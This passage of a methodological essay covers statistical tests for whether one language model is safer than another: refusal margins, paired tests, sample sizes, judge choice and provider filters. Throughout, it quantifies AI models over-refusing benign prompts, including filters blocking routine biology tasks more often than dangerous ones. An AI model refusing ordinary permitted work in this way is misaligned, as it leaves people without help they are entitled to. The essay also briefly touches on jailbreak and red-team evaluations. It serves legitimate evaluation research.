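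Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* set a margin of five percentage points in advance for both sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). It planned to test for superiority only after establishing non-inferiority, an order that needs no further correction for multiple testing. A tester of language models can do the same. If the whole interval for the refusal difference lies below zero, A refuses strictly fewer benign prompts.

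On the public FORTRESS prompts, Llama 3.1 70B refuses six of 500 benign prompts and Mixtral 8x22B refuses 12. If we treat their answers as independent, the difference is −1.2 ± 1.65 points. That doesn't establish that Llama refuses fewer, but it rules out an increase of half a point over Mixtral. Llama's risk score is also far lower, so it dominates Mixtral with a half-point margin. Llama missed dominating Qwen 2.5 72B by a single refusal, but it does dominate Qwen with a two-point margin.

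But two points is a large margin for that second pair. Qwen refuses 1% of benign prompts, so a model could refuse three times as many and still be within the margin. Two points would be trivial among models that refuse half of a deliberately hard set. The margin should therefore depend on the prompts and on how much a refusal harms the people who use the model.

Margins can also add up across releases. If each new model may refuse two points more than the last, five releases can raise refusals by ten points while each passes its test. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* warns of the same gradual deterioration in diagnostic tests, and recommends non-inferiority designs only where the existing test already performs very well. For language models, comparing every release with one fixed older model would limit the drift.

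### Why the same prompts help

The intervals so far treat the two models' answers as independent. In practice, models tend to fail on the same prompts, and only the prompts on which they differ help show which one refuses more.

Suppose two models answer the same 500 benign prompts and each refuses 25, or 5%:

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 467 | 8 |
| **A refuses** | 8 | 17 |

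Write *n*(A) for the number of prompts that only A refuses, *n*(B) for the number that only B refuses, and *n* for the total. The difference in refusal rates and its standard error, which measures its typical random error, are

Difference = [*n*(A) − *n*(B)] / *n*

Standard error = √( *n*(A) + *n*(B) − [*n*(A) − *n*(B)]² / *n* ) / *n*

Here the difference is zero and the standard error is √16 / 500, or 0.8 points. If the answers were independent, the models would differ on about 48 prompts instead of 16, and the standard error would be 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way:

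| | Models differ on | Standard error | 95% interval | Passes a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | about 9.5% of prompts | 1.4 points | ±2.7 points | No |
| Answers that mostly agree | 3.2% of prompts | 0.8 points | ±1.6 points | Yes |

Both rows have the same refusal rates and number of prompts, but only the second has a small enough error to establish the claim. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the reduction in error from pairing "free" and recommends that reports on two or more models include the paired differences. Readers can't calculate the smaller error from the two published rates alone, because the rates don't show how often the models agree.

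McNemar's test uses the same disagreements to check whether the difference could be zero, so it suits the harm claim, which has no margin. If the models were equally likely to give harmful help, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Refusal researchers already use the test to compare one model under two conditions. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) applies it to the same prompts in English and Somali, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applies it to OR-Bench prompts with and without an opening that invokes legal authority.

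In the coin-toss argument, five tosses all land the same way, in a direction chosen beforehand, with probability 1/32 (3.1%), and six with probability 1/64 (1.6%). At the 2.5% level, the exact test therefore needs a gap of at least six prompts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, find the exact test too cautious and prefer the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and lowers the minimum to five prompts. A gap of one, two or three prompts is too small to establish dominance with either version, and eight of the nine near misses in the per-category comparison on OR-Bench had gaps that small.

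Formulas based on the normal curve, such as the standard error above, also become unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) notes that such methods can exceed their stated error rate in small and medium samples, and compares exact alternatives.

### How many prompts are enough?

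A test can also miss real dominance. Its power is the chance that it detects dominance when it exists, and requiring both claims to pass lowers that chance. If each claim has an 80% chance of passing and the two are independent, both pass only 64% of the time. For both to pass 80% of the time, each needs about a 90% chance. In a medical example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials*, the increase from 80% to 90% power per claim raises the number of patients per group from 64 to 83.

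For one claim with 90% power, the number of prompts is roughly

*n* = 10.5 × *d* / *g*²

where *d* is the share of prompts on which the models differ. For the harm claim, *g* is the true gap between the harmful compliance rates. For the refusal claim, it is the distance from the true difference to the margin, so two models that refuse equally often under a 2-point margin have a *g* of 2 points. The number 10.5 is (1.96 + 1.28)², which combines the 2.5% error level with the 90% power.

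| Gap *g* | Models differ on 3% of prompts | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,150 | 10,500 | 21,000 |
| 2 points | 790 | 2,630 | 5,250 |
| 3 points | 350 | 1,170 | 2,330 |
| 5 points | not possible | 420 | 840 |

(The last row applies to the harm claim. Two models can't have a 5-point gap if they differ on only 3% of prompts.)

Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed. In the earlier example, 500 benign prompts were enough to pass the test when both models happened to refuse exactly 25. But a test of that size would pass only about 70% of the time, because A would sometimes refuse several more than B by chance.

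Existing prompt sets can detect only fairly large differences in harm. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, and if two models differ on 10% of them, the gap in harm between the models must be about seven points to be detected. RefusalBench has 15 clearly dangerous prompts. If each model's majority answer counts once per prompt, the exact test needs a gap of six prompts, or 40 points.

The closest medical parallel is comparing diagnostic tests on sensitivity and specificity. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) uses a more exact formula that can give smaller sample sizes. In its example, which compares two kinds of scan for pancreatic cancer, the study needs 74 patients with the disease and 47 without. Because researchers don't know in advance who has the disease, they must recruit 157 people to find 74 who do. Someone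 testing a language model can write as many harmful and benign prompts as each claim requires.

Establishing dominance in every category takes far more data. With 20 independent conditions, each at 90% power, all of them pass only 12% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each condition needs about 99% power. If the models refuse equally often but differ on 3% of benign prompts, and the margin is two points, that means about 1,350 benign prompts in each of ten categories. This is one reason to add conditions only for the most serious categories. The FDA similarly advises caution about requiring success on more than two measures.

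### What zero errors can establish

When a model makes no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. *SomaliBench Eval* had the same problem with bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing prompts at random from the results. Two models had refused all 100 prompts in one language, so every redraw also gave 100%. The paper instead reports an interval of 96% to 100% for them.

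A quick alternative is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials with more than 30 patients. If *n* cases produce no events, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no events:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no harmful answers to 655 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.46%, using a one-sided error rate of 5%. At the 2.5% error rate used in the dominance test, the upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts.

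### Prompts that come in groups

All these formulas assume that each prompt adds independent information. On RefusalBench, the 235 answers to benign prompts come from 47 prompts asked five times each. If a model never refuses any of them, the upper limit on its refusal rate seems to be 3/235, or 1.3%. But if the model always gives the same response to a repeated prompt, there are only 47 independent observations and the limit is about 6%. For the 15 dangerous prompts, the limit rises from 4% to 18%.

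Repeating prompts helps when a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. But no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't show how the model would handle other questions.

The same problem arises when prompts are variations on one idea, like OR-Bench's five rewrites of each seed. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating a group as one observation if its results always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does both paired and clustered calculations.

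Pairing each harmful prompt with a similar benign one doesn't cause this problem by itself, since the two prompts count towards different rates. The pairing may make the two tests correlated, but the intersection-union argument still holds when they are.

In Weidener and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, all 23 disagreements went the same way. If they were independent coin tosses, the probability of a split that extreme in either direction would be about one in four million. But the prompts come in bundles of three, so the disagreements may not be independent, and all 23 could come from as few as eight bundles. Treating each of those eight bundles as one toss raises the probability to 0.8%, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

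Testers can check their whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples of answers from one model. If the procedure often finds a difference, its intervals are too narrow. This problem seems common, since the paper cites work by Messing that found typical standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small.

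### Recounting the open-weight audit

Al Hasan and Biswas report a 95% interval for every rate in their audit. The counts below are new calculations that use the intervals in their table to recount the 231 model pairs on OR-Bench. A pair is ordered if the data establish that one model is better on both rates, and incomparable if they establish that each model is better on one. Otherwise the pair is undecided, because the two models are too close to call on at least one rate.

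| Standard of evidence | Ordered | Incomparable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates exactly as printed | 96 | 135 | 0 |
| Intervals don't overlap on either rate | 56 | 100 | 75 |
| The same, with the rule of three for zero counts | 54 | 98 | 79 |
| Interval for the difference excludes zero on both rates | 59 | 109 | 63 |

The third row corrects the five models listed in the audit with harmful compliance of 0.00 ± 0.00. The widths of the other intervals imply that the audit used about 655 toxic prompts, so the upper limit for these five is 0.46%. The last row keeps this correction and is the fairest standard, because separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between two models is clear. Under it, 59 of the 96 ordered pairs remain, which reduces their share of all pairs from 42% to 26%. A few of these results depend on rounding in the printed table.

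Undecided and incomparable pairs of models should be handled differently. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers and refused 10.38% of benign prompts, while Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 13.79% of toxic prompts and refused 0.04% of benign ones. More prompts of the same kind would almost certainly leave them incomparable, so anyone choosing between them has to weigh the two kinds of error. Llama 3.1 8B appears to dominate Bllossom, but the pair is undecided on harm because Llama gave about three harmful answers and Bllossom about six. More toxic prompts could settle that comparison without any need to weigh the errors.

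The programs that Sankaran and colleagues call "incomparable" would count as undecided here. Confusing "undecided" with "incomparable" makes a small test look like evidence of a trade-off. A test with only a handful of prompts could not show that any model dominates another, so every model would appear to belong to the undominated set.

Of the 63 undecided pairs, 58 are undecided because the models' harm rates are too close to call, and only five because of refusal rates. The audit used about 80,000 benign prompts, over a hundred times as many as the toxic ones, so its refusal rates are already very precise. Even if the five rewrites of each seed always got the same response, which would make the refusal intervals more than twice as wide, 56 of the 59 ordered pairs would remain ordered. A tester who can afford more prompts should add toxic ones. Publishing the models' individual answers would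 also help, since these counts have to treat the answers as independent.

The choice of margin changes the count more than sampling error does. If the harm difference must be clear but A may refuse up to half a point more than B, 76 pairs pass. With a two-point margin, 90 pass, slightly more than the 86 that meet the definition of safety dominance on the printed rates. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore change the count substantially.

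#### Many pairs at once

The two tests for a single pair of models need no correction, but a leaderboard must correct for comparing many pairs. With 22 models there are 462 possible claims that one model dominates another, since either model in a pair could be the dominant one. If every claim were false and had a 2.5% chance of passing, about 12 would pass. This is a worst case, because most false claims are much less likely to pass, but a reader who searches the table for a striking result may well find a false one.

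*Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) addresses a problem with the same structure in medicine, where researchers judge many diagnostic tests on both sensitivity and specificity. It combines the two measures within each test by the intersection-union rule and corrects for multiple comparisons only across tests.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 2.5% by the number of claims. Holm's method is slightly less strict. For dominance, it works like this:

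1. For each claim, calculate a *p*-value for harm and one for refusals. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the claim if there were no real advantage (or, for refusals, if the increase were exactly at the margin).
2. Keep the larger of the two, because both parts must pass.
3. Sort the claims from the smallest *p*-value to the largest.
4. Compare the first with 2.5%/462, the second with 2.5%/461, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

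In the audit, the correction roughly doubles the width of the intervals, and about 45 of the 59 ordered pairs remain ordered. A developer who names one comparison in advance, such as a new model against the one it replaces, can skip the correction, but a developer who tests the new model against 20 others and announces only the wins still needs it.

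## Can the choice of prompts or judge create or remove dominance?

Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effect of which kind of prompt was chosen or which judge labels the answers. Claude 3 Opus refuses 91% of OR-Bench's hard benign subset but only 9% of the full set, while the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses 57.4% of the hard subset and 34.7% of the full set. Claude accepts fewer toxic prompts (1.9% against 5.3%), so it dominates GPT-3.5 Turbo when benign refusals are measured on the full set, but neither model dominates when they are measured on the hard subset.

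### The same models on two benign sets

Cui and colleagues publish refusal rates on the full set for 20 of their 32 models. The toxic prompts stay the same, so any change in dominance comes from the benign side. These counts are new calculations from their tables:

| | Pairs, of 190 |
|---|---|
| Ordered on the hard subset | 20 (11%) |
| Ordered on the full set | 28 (15%) |
| Same model dominates on both | 8 |
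| Ordered on the hard subset only | 9 |
| Ordered on the full set only | 17 |
| Dominance reversed | 3 |

The two totals are fairly close, but fewer than half of the 20 pairs ordered on the hard subset keep their order on the full set.

Much of the change comes from how Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts. A prompt qualified if at least three large models refused it, and the paper names six of these models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If only these six were used, at least three of them refused every hard prompt, so their refusal rates on the subset must average at least 50%, however rarely they refuse other prompts. This minimum doesn't apply to models outside the group. The six actually average 62% on the subset, while the five that also have results on the full set average 6% there.

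This puts the selecting models at a disadvantage. On the hard subset, those five models dominate another model in one pair and are dominated in nine. On the full set, they dominate in nine pairs and are dominated in one.

Gemini 1.0 Pro benefits from the selection, although it isn't one of the six models used to select the hard subset. On the full set, it dominates none of the other 19 models and is dominated by six, but on the hard subset it dominates four and is dominated by none. The difference is mostly due to sexual prompts. Gemini refuses 53.6% of the benign sexual prompts in the full set, and these refusals make up about half of all its refusals there. The selecting models answer most of these prompts, so few of them reached the hard subset, where Gemini refuses only 15.1% of the sexual prompts.

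Cui and colleagues also used different judges for the two sets, a keyword search for the full set and GPT-4 for the hard one. When they tried both methods on a sample of answers from six models, the keyword search gave refusal rates 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points lower. That difference is far too small to explain a fall from 91% to 9%, but it could change which model refuses more in a close pair such as Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, which refuse 20.9% and 20.8% of the full set.

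Selecting prompts that models refuse also concentrates labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass their moderation are toxic. Suppose that three or more models refuse 60% of those toxic prompts but only 5% of the benign ones. Of 1,000 prompts, about 11 toxic and 49 benign ones would then enter the hard subset, making it 18% toxic, and a model would be penalised for correctly refusing the toxic ones. Experts later checked the subset and presumably removed many of these mistakes.

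Neither the full set nor the hard set is neutral, but the full set is probably the better choice for a buyer. A hard set is still useful for distinguishing between models that rarely refuse, but the tester should select its prompts using models outside the comparison.

Even two tests designed to measure the same thing can rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new borderline prompts and compares models' refusal scores on them with their scores on XSTest. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores is −0.16. If there are no ties, the tests agree on which model refuses less in about 42% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

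### Why a new benign set rarely reverses dominance

Changing the benign prompts can create or remove dominance, but there is a firm limit on what it can do:

**If the harmful prompts and their judge stay fixed, a new benign set can reverse dominance only between models with equal harmful compliance rates.**

To prove this, suppose *h*(A) < *h*(B). B cannot dominate A, because that would require B's harmful compliance rate to be no higher than A's. Changing the benign prompts does not affect either model's harmful compliance rate, so either A dominates B or the two are incomparable. If *h*(A) = *h*(B), the model that refuses fewer benign prompts dominates, and a new benign set can change which model that is. Safety dominance requires a strictly lower harmful compliance rate, so a new benign set can never reverse it.

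All three reversals on OR-Bench fit this rule:

| Models | Toxic prompts accepted by each | Refusals, hard subset | Refusals, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B v Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 91.0% v 96.0% | 14.9% v 13.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet v Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 94.4% v 96.0% | 20.8% v 13.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro v Llama 3 70B | 21.3% | 9.7% v 37.7% | 5.2% v 2.2% |

These ties are exact. Going by the category figures, the first three models each accept two toxic prompts, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B each accept 145. In all three pairs, the model that loses on the hard subset is one of the models used to select it.

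A dishonest tester can still manipulate the result within this limit. If A has the lower harm rate, the tester can remove A's dominance by adding enough benign prompts that only A refuses, or create it by adding enough that only B refuses. As with harm categories, the tester has to fix the benign set in advance.

By the same argument, if the benign refusal rates stay fixed, a new harmful set can reverse dominance only between models that refuse benign prompts equally often. Neither limit applies when both sets change. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen 2 7B has lower rates of both errors than Bllossom on OR-Bench, but Bllossom has lower rates of both on XSTest. The XSTest difference in harm is only one or two answers, so it is weak evidence of a real reversal, but it shows that one is possible.

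### How much depends on the judge?

Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, label the same answers. The two judges' results correlated at 0.990 for benign refusals but at 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, both judges found that Llama 3.1 8B refused just under 9% of benign prompts, but the Llama judge labeled 0.11% of the answers to toxic prompts unsafe and the Qwen judge labeled 1.12% unsafe. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help, or a safety warning before the help.

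A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but judging whether an answer is harmful requires deciding how much help is too much. A dominance test uses both the refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate, so an unreliable harm judge makes the test unreliable even if the refusal judge is accurate.

The audit's table of results for each model uses only the Llama judge, so we can't count how many of the 96 ordered pairs on OR-Bench both judges would order. But in 95 of those pairs, the models have different benign refusal rates. If a second judge leaves the order of those rates unchanged, its harm labels could remove dominance from these pairs but couldn't reverse it. The 0.990 correlation makes an unchanged order likely for all but the closest pairs.

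The audit's human check doesn't establish which judge was right. One author reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These figures can't both be correct, because a person can agree with at most one of two judges that give different labels, so the two counts should total no more than 50. The appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check.

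Other studies find smaller gaps between the two kinds of judgement:

- *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judges with three others. The extra judges agreed with the main ones on 85% to 91% of answers to harmful prompts and on 94% to 95% of answers to benign ones. The harmful compliance rate of the defence it tested stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% under all four harm judges, so most of the disagreements cancelled out.
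- In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed about equally well on harm and refusals. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.67 for harm and 0.65 for refusals.
- Newer judges don't necessarily agree more. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of free-form answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%.

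Raw agreement can overstate how reliable judges are when unsafe answers are rare. Claude and GPT-4o agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 95.2% of 250 cases, so they disagreed on 12. Each judge called only about 20 answers unsafe, and 12 is more than half of that.

#### Stricter judges and different orders

If a stricter judge doubles every model's harm rate, the models stay in the same order, so dominance doesn't change. It changes only if the judge is stricter with some models' answers than with others'.

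Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 differently worded judge prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information someone could act on, but DeepSeek V3's harm rate still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording.

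The order of the models changed much less. In Zhang's table, 11 of the 15 pairs keep the same strict order under all 12 prompts, two tie under one prompt, and two reverse. Both reversals involve Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged its own answers as well as the other models'. Zhang reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the rankings, which means that two prompts agree on roughly 94% of pairs on average. In a second experiment that also varied the judge model, tau fell to 0.74, or agreement on about 87% of pairs.

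These results suggest that the choice of judge affects dominance less than a 24-point swing implies, as long as the same judge scores both models. Comparing rates from different judges is much riskier. DeepSeek V3 has a higher harm rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all 12 prompts, but someone who took DeepSeek's lowest rate (13.3%) from one report and Claude's highest (21.9%) from another would conclude that Claude's rate is higher.

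Most of the variation also comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their measured harm rate varied by 39.6 points, and no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Judges apparently disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. A tester who cares about weapons or violence can avoid most of this problem by leaving copyright requests out.

### When a filter blocks the prompt

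Evaluators must decide how to score prompts that the provider's filter blocked. Knight and colleagues give a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero but don't count a blocked benign prompt as a refusal. Both choices are reasonable on their own, since a blocked request does no harm and a block by a separate filter isn't a refusal by the model. But together they can change whether one model dominates another when the models come from different providers.

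Suppose model A has no filter, and model B's provider adds one that blocks 150 of 500 harmful prompts and 100 of 500 benign ones. For simplicity, assume B would have handled the blocked prompts about as well as the rest.

| | Risk score | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Model B without its filter | 30 | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Model B with its filter, FORTRESS rule | 21 | 20 of 400 (5%) |
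| Model B with its filter, blocks count as refusals | 21 | 120 of 500 (24%) |

Without the filter, the models are incomparable. Under the FORTRESS rule, B dominates A, although nearly a quarter of harmless requests to B now go unanswered.

A tester can avoid this by treating both kinds of prompt alike. To compare the models themselves, the tester should leave out blocked prompts of both kinds, which gives B a risk score of 30 and a refusal rate of 5%. To compare the services people use, the tester should count blocked prompts of both kinds, which gives B a risk score of 21 and a refusal rate of 24%. Either way, A and B are incomparable. B dominates only when blocked harmful prompts count toward its risk score but blocked benign prompts are left out of its refusal rate.

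The problem gets worse as filters get stricter. A filter that blocked every harmful prompt and nearly every benign one could score zero on both measures if the model answered the few benign prompts that got through.

#### Biology agents and their filters

Filters can account for most of the refusals in a test. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 biology tasks, of which 61 were routine tasks from published research and 46 were red-team tasks with a danger hidden in the attached data. In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that it is a toxin. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets a model use tools and files). They counted both the model's own refusals and blocks by the provider.

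The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine attempts and between 1% and 62% of red-team attempts. Provider filters caused most refusals in the majority of combinations. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of its routine attempts and the model itself refused another 4%, for a total refusal rate of 44%. Excluding blocked attempts, as FORTRESS does, would lower the rate to about 7%. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another test of biology agents, also counts a provider's block as a refusal.

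Nearly every combination refused more of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in the routine tasks, while the danger in the red-team tasks is in data the filters don't examine. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. If the rates roughly follow a joint normal distribution, one combination would dominate the other in only about 14% of pairs.

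Neither rate is purely an error rate, though. Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal agent might refuse some routine tasks. On the red-team tasks, an agent counts as accepting if it attempts an answer, so acceptance shows that it missed the danger but not that its harmful help was effective. About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result, and the refusal rates count those runs as not blocked, so a model that often crashes would seem to refuse less.

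### Dominance under every reasonable setting

If the verdict can depend on the benign set, the judge or the treatment of blocked prompts, a stricter rule is to require dominance under every reasonable choice. A setting is one combination of prompts, judge and model instructions.

**Model A robustly dominates model B if A is no worse on either rate in every setting on a fixed list, and better on at least one rate in at least one setting.**

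Each comparison must test both models under the same setting. Like ordinary dominance, this relation is transitive and can't form a cycle. Adding settings to the list makes the relation harder to satisfy, as adding harm categories did, but the difficulty grows more slowly if most settings rank models in nearly the same order.

With the hard and full benign sets of OR-Bench as the two settings, eight of the 190 pairs pass. In four of them the models tie on harm, so only the other four also meet the standard for safety dominance:

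| Better model | Worse model | Toxic prompts accepted | Refusals, hard subset | Refusals, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 32B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 4.4% v 5.3% | 50.7% v 57.4% | 7.6% v 34.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | Qwen 1.5 7B | 7.9% v 15.0% | 38.4% v 39.2% | 2.4% v 4.4% |
| Mistral Small | Llama 3 70B | 20.3% v 21.3% | 13.3% v 37.7% | 1.5% v 2.2% |
| Mistral Small | Mistral Medium | 20.3% v 22.5% | 13.3% v 13.9% | 1.5% v 2.6% |

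Some of these margins are small enough to be sampling error, so a full test would also need confidence intervals in each setting.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measure how consistently two models keep the same order on one score across test settings. They count the settings in which A scores strictly higher and those in which B does, then divide the smaller count by the total number of settings. The result is zero exactly when the order never strictly reverses. On XSTest, they compared three open-weight models under 48 settings that varied the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the scoring method and the randomness of the answers. The least stable pair scored 0.292, because 14 of the 48 settings reversed the more common order. All six possible rankings of the three models appeared, and five still appeared when only the more standard settings were kept. They conclude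 that "safer than" describes a model together with its test setup. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and compressed to run on consumer hardware, so larger models may be more stable. To test for dominance, the same check has to be run on each rate separately, and the same model must come out ahead on both.

Randomness in the answers may affect overall refusal rates less than it affects results on individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts were refused in some runs but not in others. But such changes can cancel out in the overall rate. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on the hard subset stayed between 95.5% and 96.7%. Even that small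 range could matter for Haiku and Llama 2 70B, one of the eight pairs that pass on both benign sets. The two tie on harm, and at temperature 0 Llama refuses 96.0% of the hard prompts and Haiku 96.2%.

System prompts can have much larger effects. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four alternative system prompts on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The ranking of the providers stayed the same throughout.

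The rule works only if the list of settings is reasonable, because a single bad judge, such as a keyword search that mistakes condolences for a refusal, can prevent a finding of dominance. One way to exclude bad judges is to admit only those that agree well with people. *Single Canonical Prompts* checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and on English answers its kappa with a human annotator was 0.92 for harm and 0.95 for refusals. The tester should also settle the list before seeing the models' results.

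How long the list should be depends on the claim. A company that will run a model with one system prompt and one filter can test that setup alone, with several judges. A developer who announces that a new model is safer than the old one, without saying how people will use it, needs a much longer list.

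## What changes when harm comes in degrees?

A harmful compliance rate requires a line between answers that count as harmful help and answers that don't. Moving the line can change which model dominates, even with the same prompts, answers and judges. Weidener and colleagues had their judges separate full compliance from partial compliance, in which the model does the task but hedges and leaves out something substantial. The table treats their dual-use biology prompts as the harmful group:

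| | Full help | Partial help | Any help | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 64.3% | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 54.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 95.3% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5 | 78.3% | 11.5% | 89.8% | 0.4% |

If only full help with a harmful prompt counts as harm, Gemini dominates GPT-5.4 Mini, though it refuses only one fewer benign prompt. If any help counts, GPT-5.4 Mini does much better than Gemini on harmful prompts, so neither dominates. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5 refuse the same small number of benign prompts, so whichever does better on harmful prompts dominates. That is R1 if only full help counts and GLM-5 if any help does.

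Across the paper's 19 models, dominance orders 35 of the 171 pairs when only full help counts as compliance and 31 when any help does (these are new calculations from its tables). The same model dominates under both definitions in 25 pairs, and the order reverses in four. Weidener and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between rankings that treat partial help as compliance and rankings that treat it as refusal, and they conclude that the choice hardly matters. That may be true of the ranking as a whole, but the choice can still matter when comparing two particular models, such as R1 and GLM-5.

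Where the line is drawn also affects how much evidence a test provides. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gave two small models the same 900 jailbreak prompts. According to one judge, Qwen 2.5 7B failed to refuse 52.0% of them and Gemma 3 12B failed to refuse 28.4%, a clear advantage for Gemma. But Qwen fully complied with only 16.9% and Gemma with 14.2%. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for that second difference is 2.7 ± 3.3 points, which includes zero, so the comparison is undecided. Full compliance is also harder to judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 8B, found no cases of it in Gemma's 900 answers, while the first judge found 128.

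### Dominance at every threshold

Instead of choosing one line, a tester can require A to do at least as well as B wherever the line falls. Let *X* be the harm score of an answer, such as the share of FORTRESS rubric questions that earn a "yes". Model A has first-order stochastic dominance over model B if, for every threshold *t*,

P(*X*(A) > *t*) ≤ P(*X*(B) > *t*)

with a strict inequality for at least one *t*. In words, A's answers exceed every level of harm no more often than B's do.

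This relation has the same justification as dominance on two error rates. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the general result: one distribution lies below another in this sense exactly when its expected value is no higher under every bounded non-decreasing function. For a scale with levels 0 to *K*, the reason is easy to see. Let *D*(*k*) be the damage that an answer at level *k* does. Then

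Expected damage = *D*(0) + Σ [*D*(*k*) − *D*(*k* − 1)] · P(*X* ≥ *k*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *K*

Each bracket is the extra damage from moving up one level, which can't be negative if worse answers do at least as much damage as milder ones. So if A reaches every level no more often than B, A's expected damage can't be higher than B's. If A reaches some level more often, anyone who thinks all the extra damage comes from moving up to that level will judge A worse.

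First-order dominance uses only the order of the levels, not the distances between them, so it suits a scale like that of Weidener and colleagues, whose steps have no numerical values. If one model ranks above another only when it dominates on harm and refuses no more benign prompts, 26 pairs among their 19 models are ordered. These are the 25 pairs above and one in which the models tie on how often they give any help.

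The average scores published for FORTRESS can't establish first-order dominance. A model that dominates at first order must have the lower average, but a lower average doesn't show that it does better at every threshold. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has a lower average risk score than Mixtral 8x22B, but it could still give complete answers more often. Knight and colleagues have released the prompts and rubrics, so a tester could score both models' answers and check.

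### When severe answers count for more

Suppose model A gives 30% of the harmful detail in every answer, while model B gives all of it in 30% of answers and none in the rest. Both have an average risk score of 30, but which one looks worse depends on the threshold:

| Harm score above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of answers | 30% of answers |
| 20 | 100% | 30% |
| 50 | 0% | 30% |
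| 90 | 0% | 30% |

Neither model dominates at first order. Someone who worries about any leak of detail will prefer B, and someone who worries about complete instructions will prefer A.

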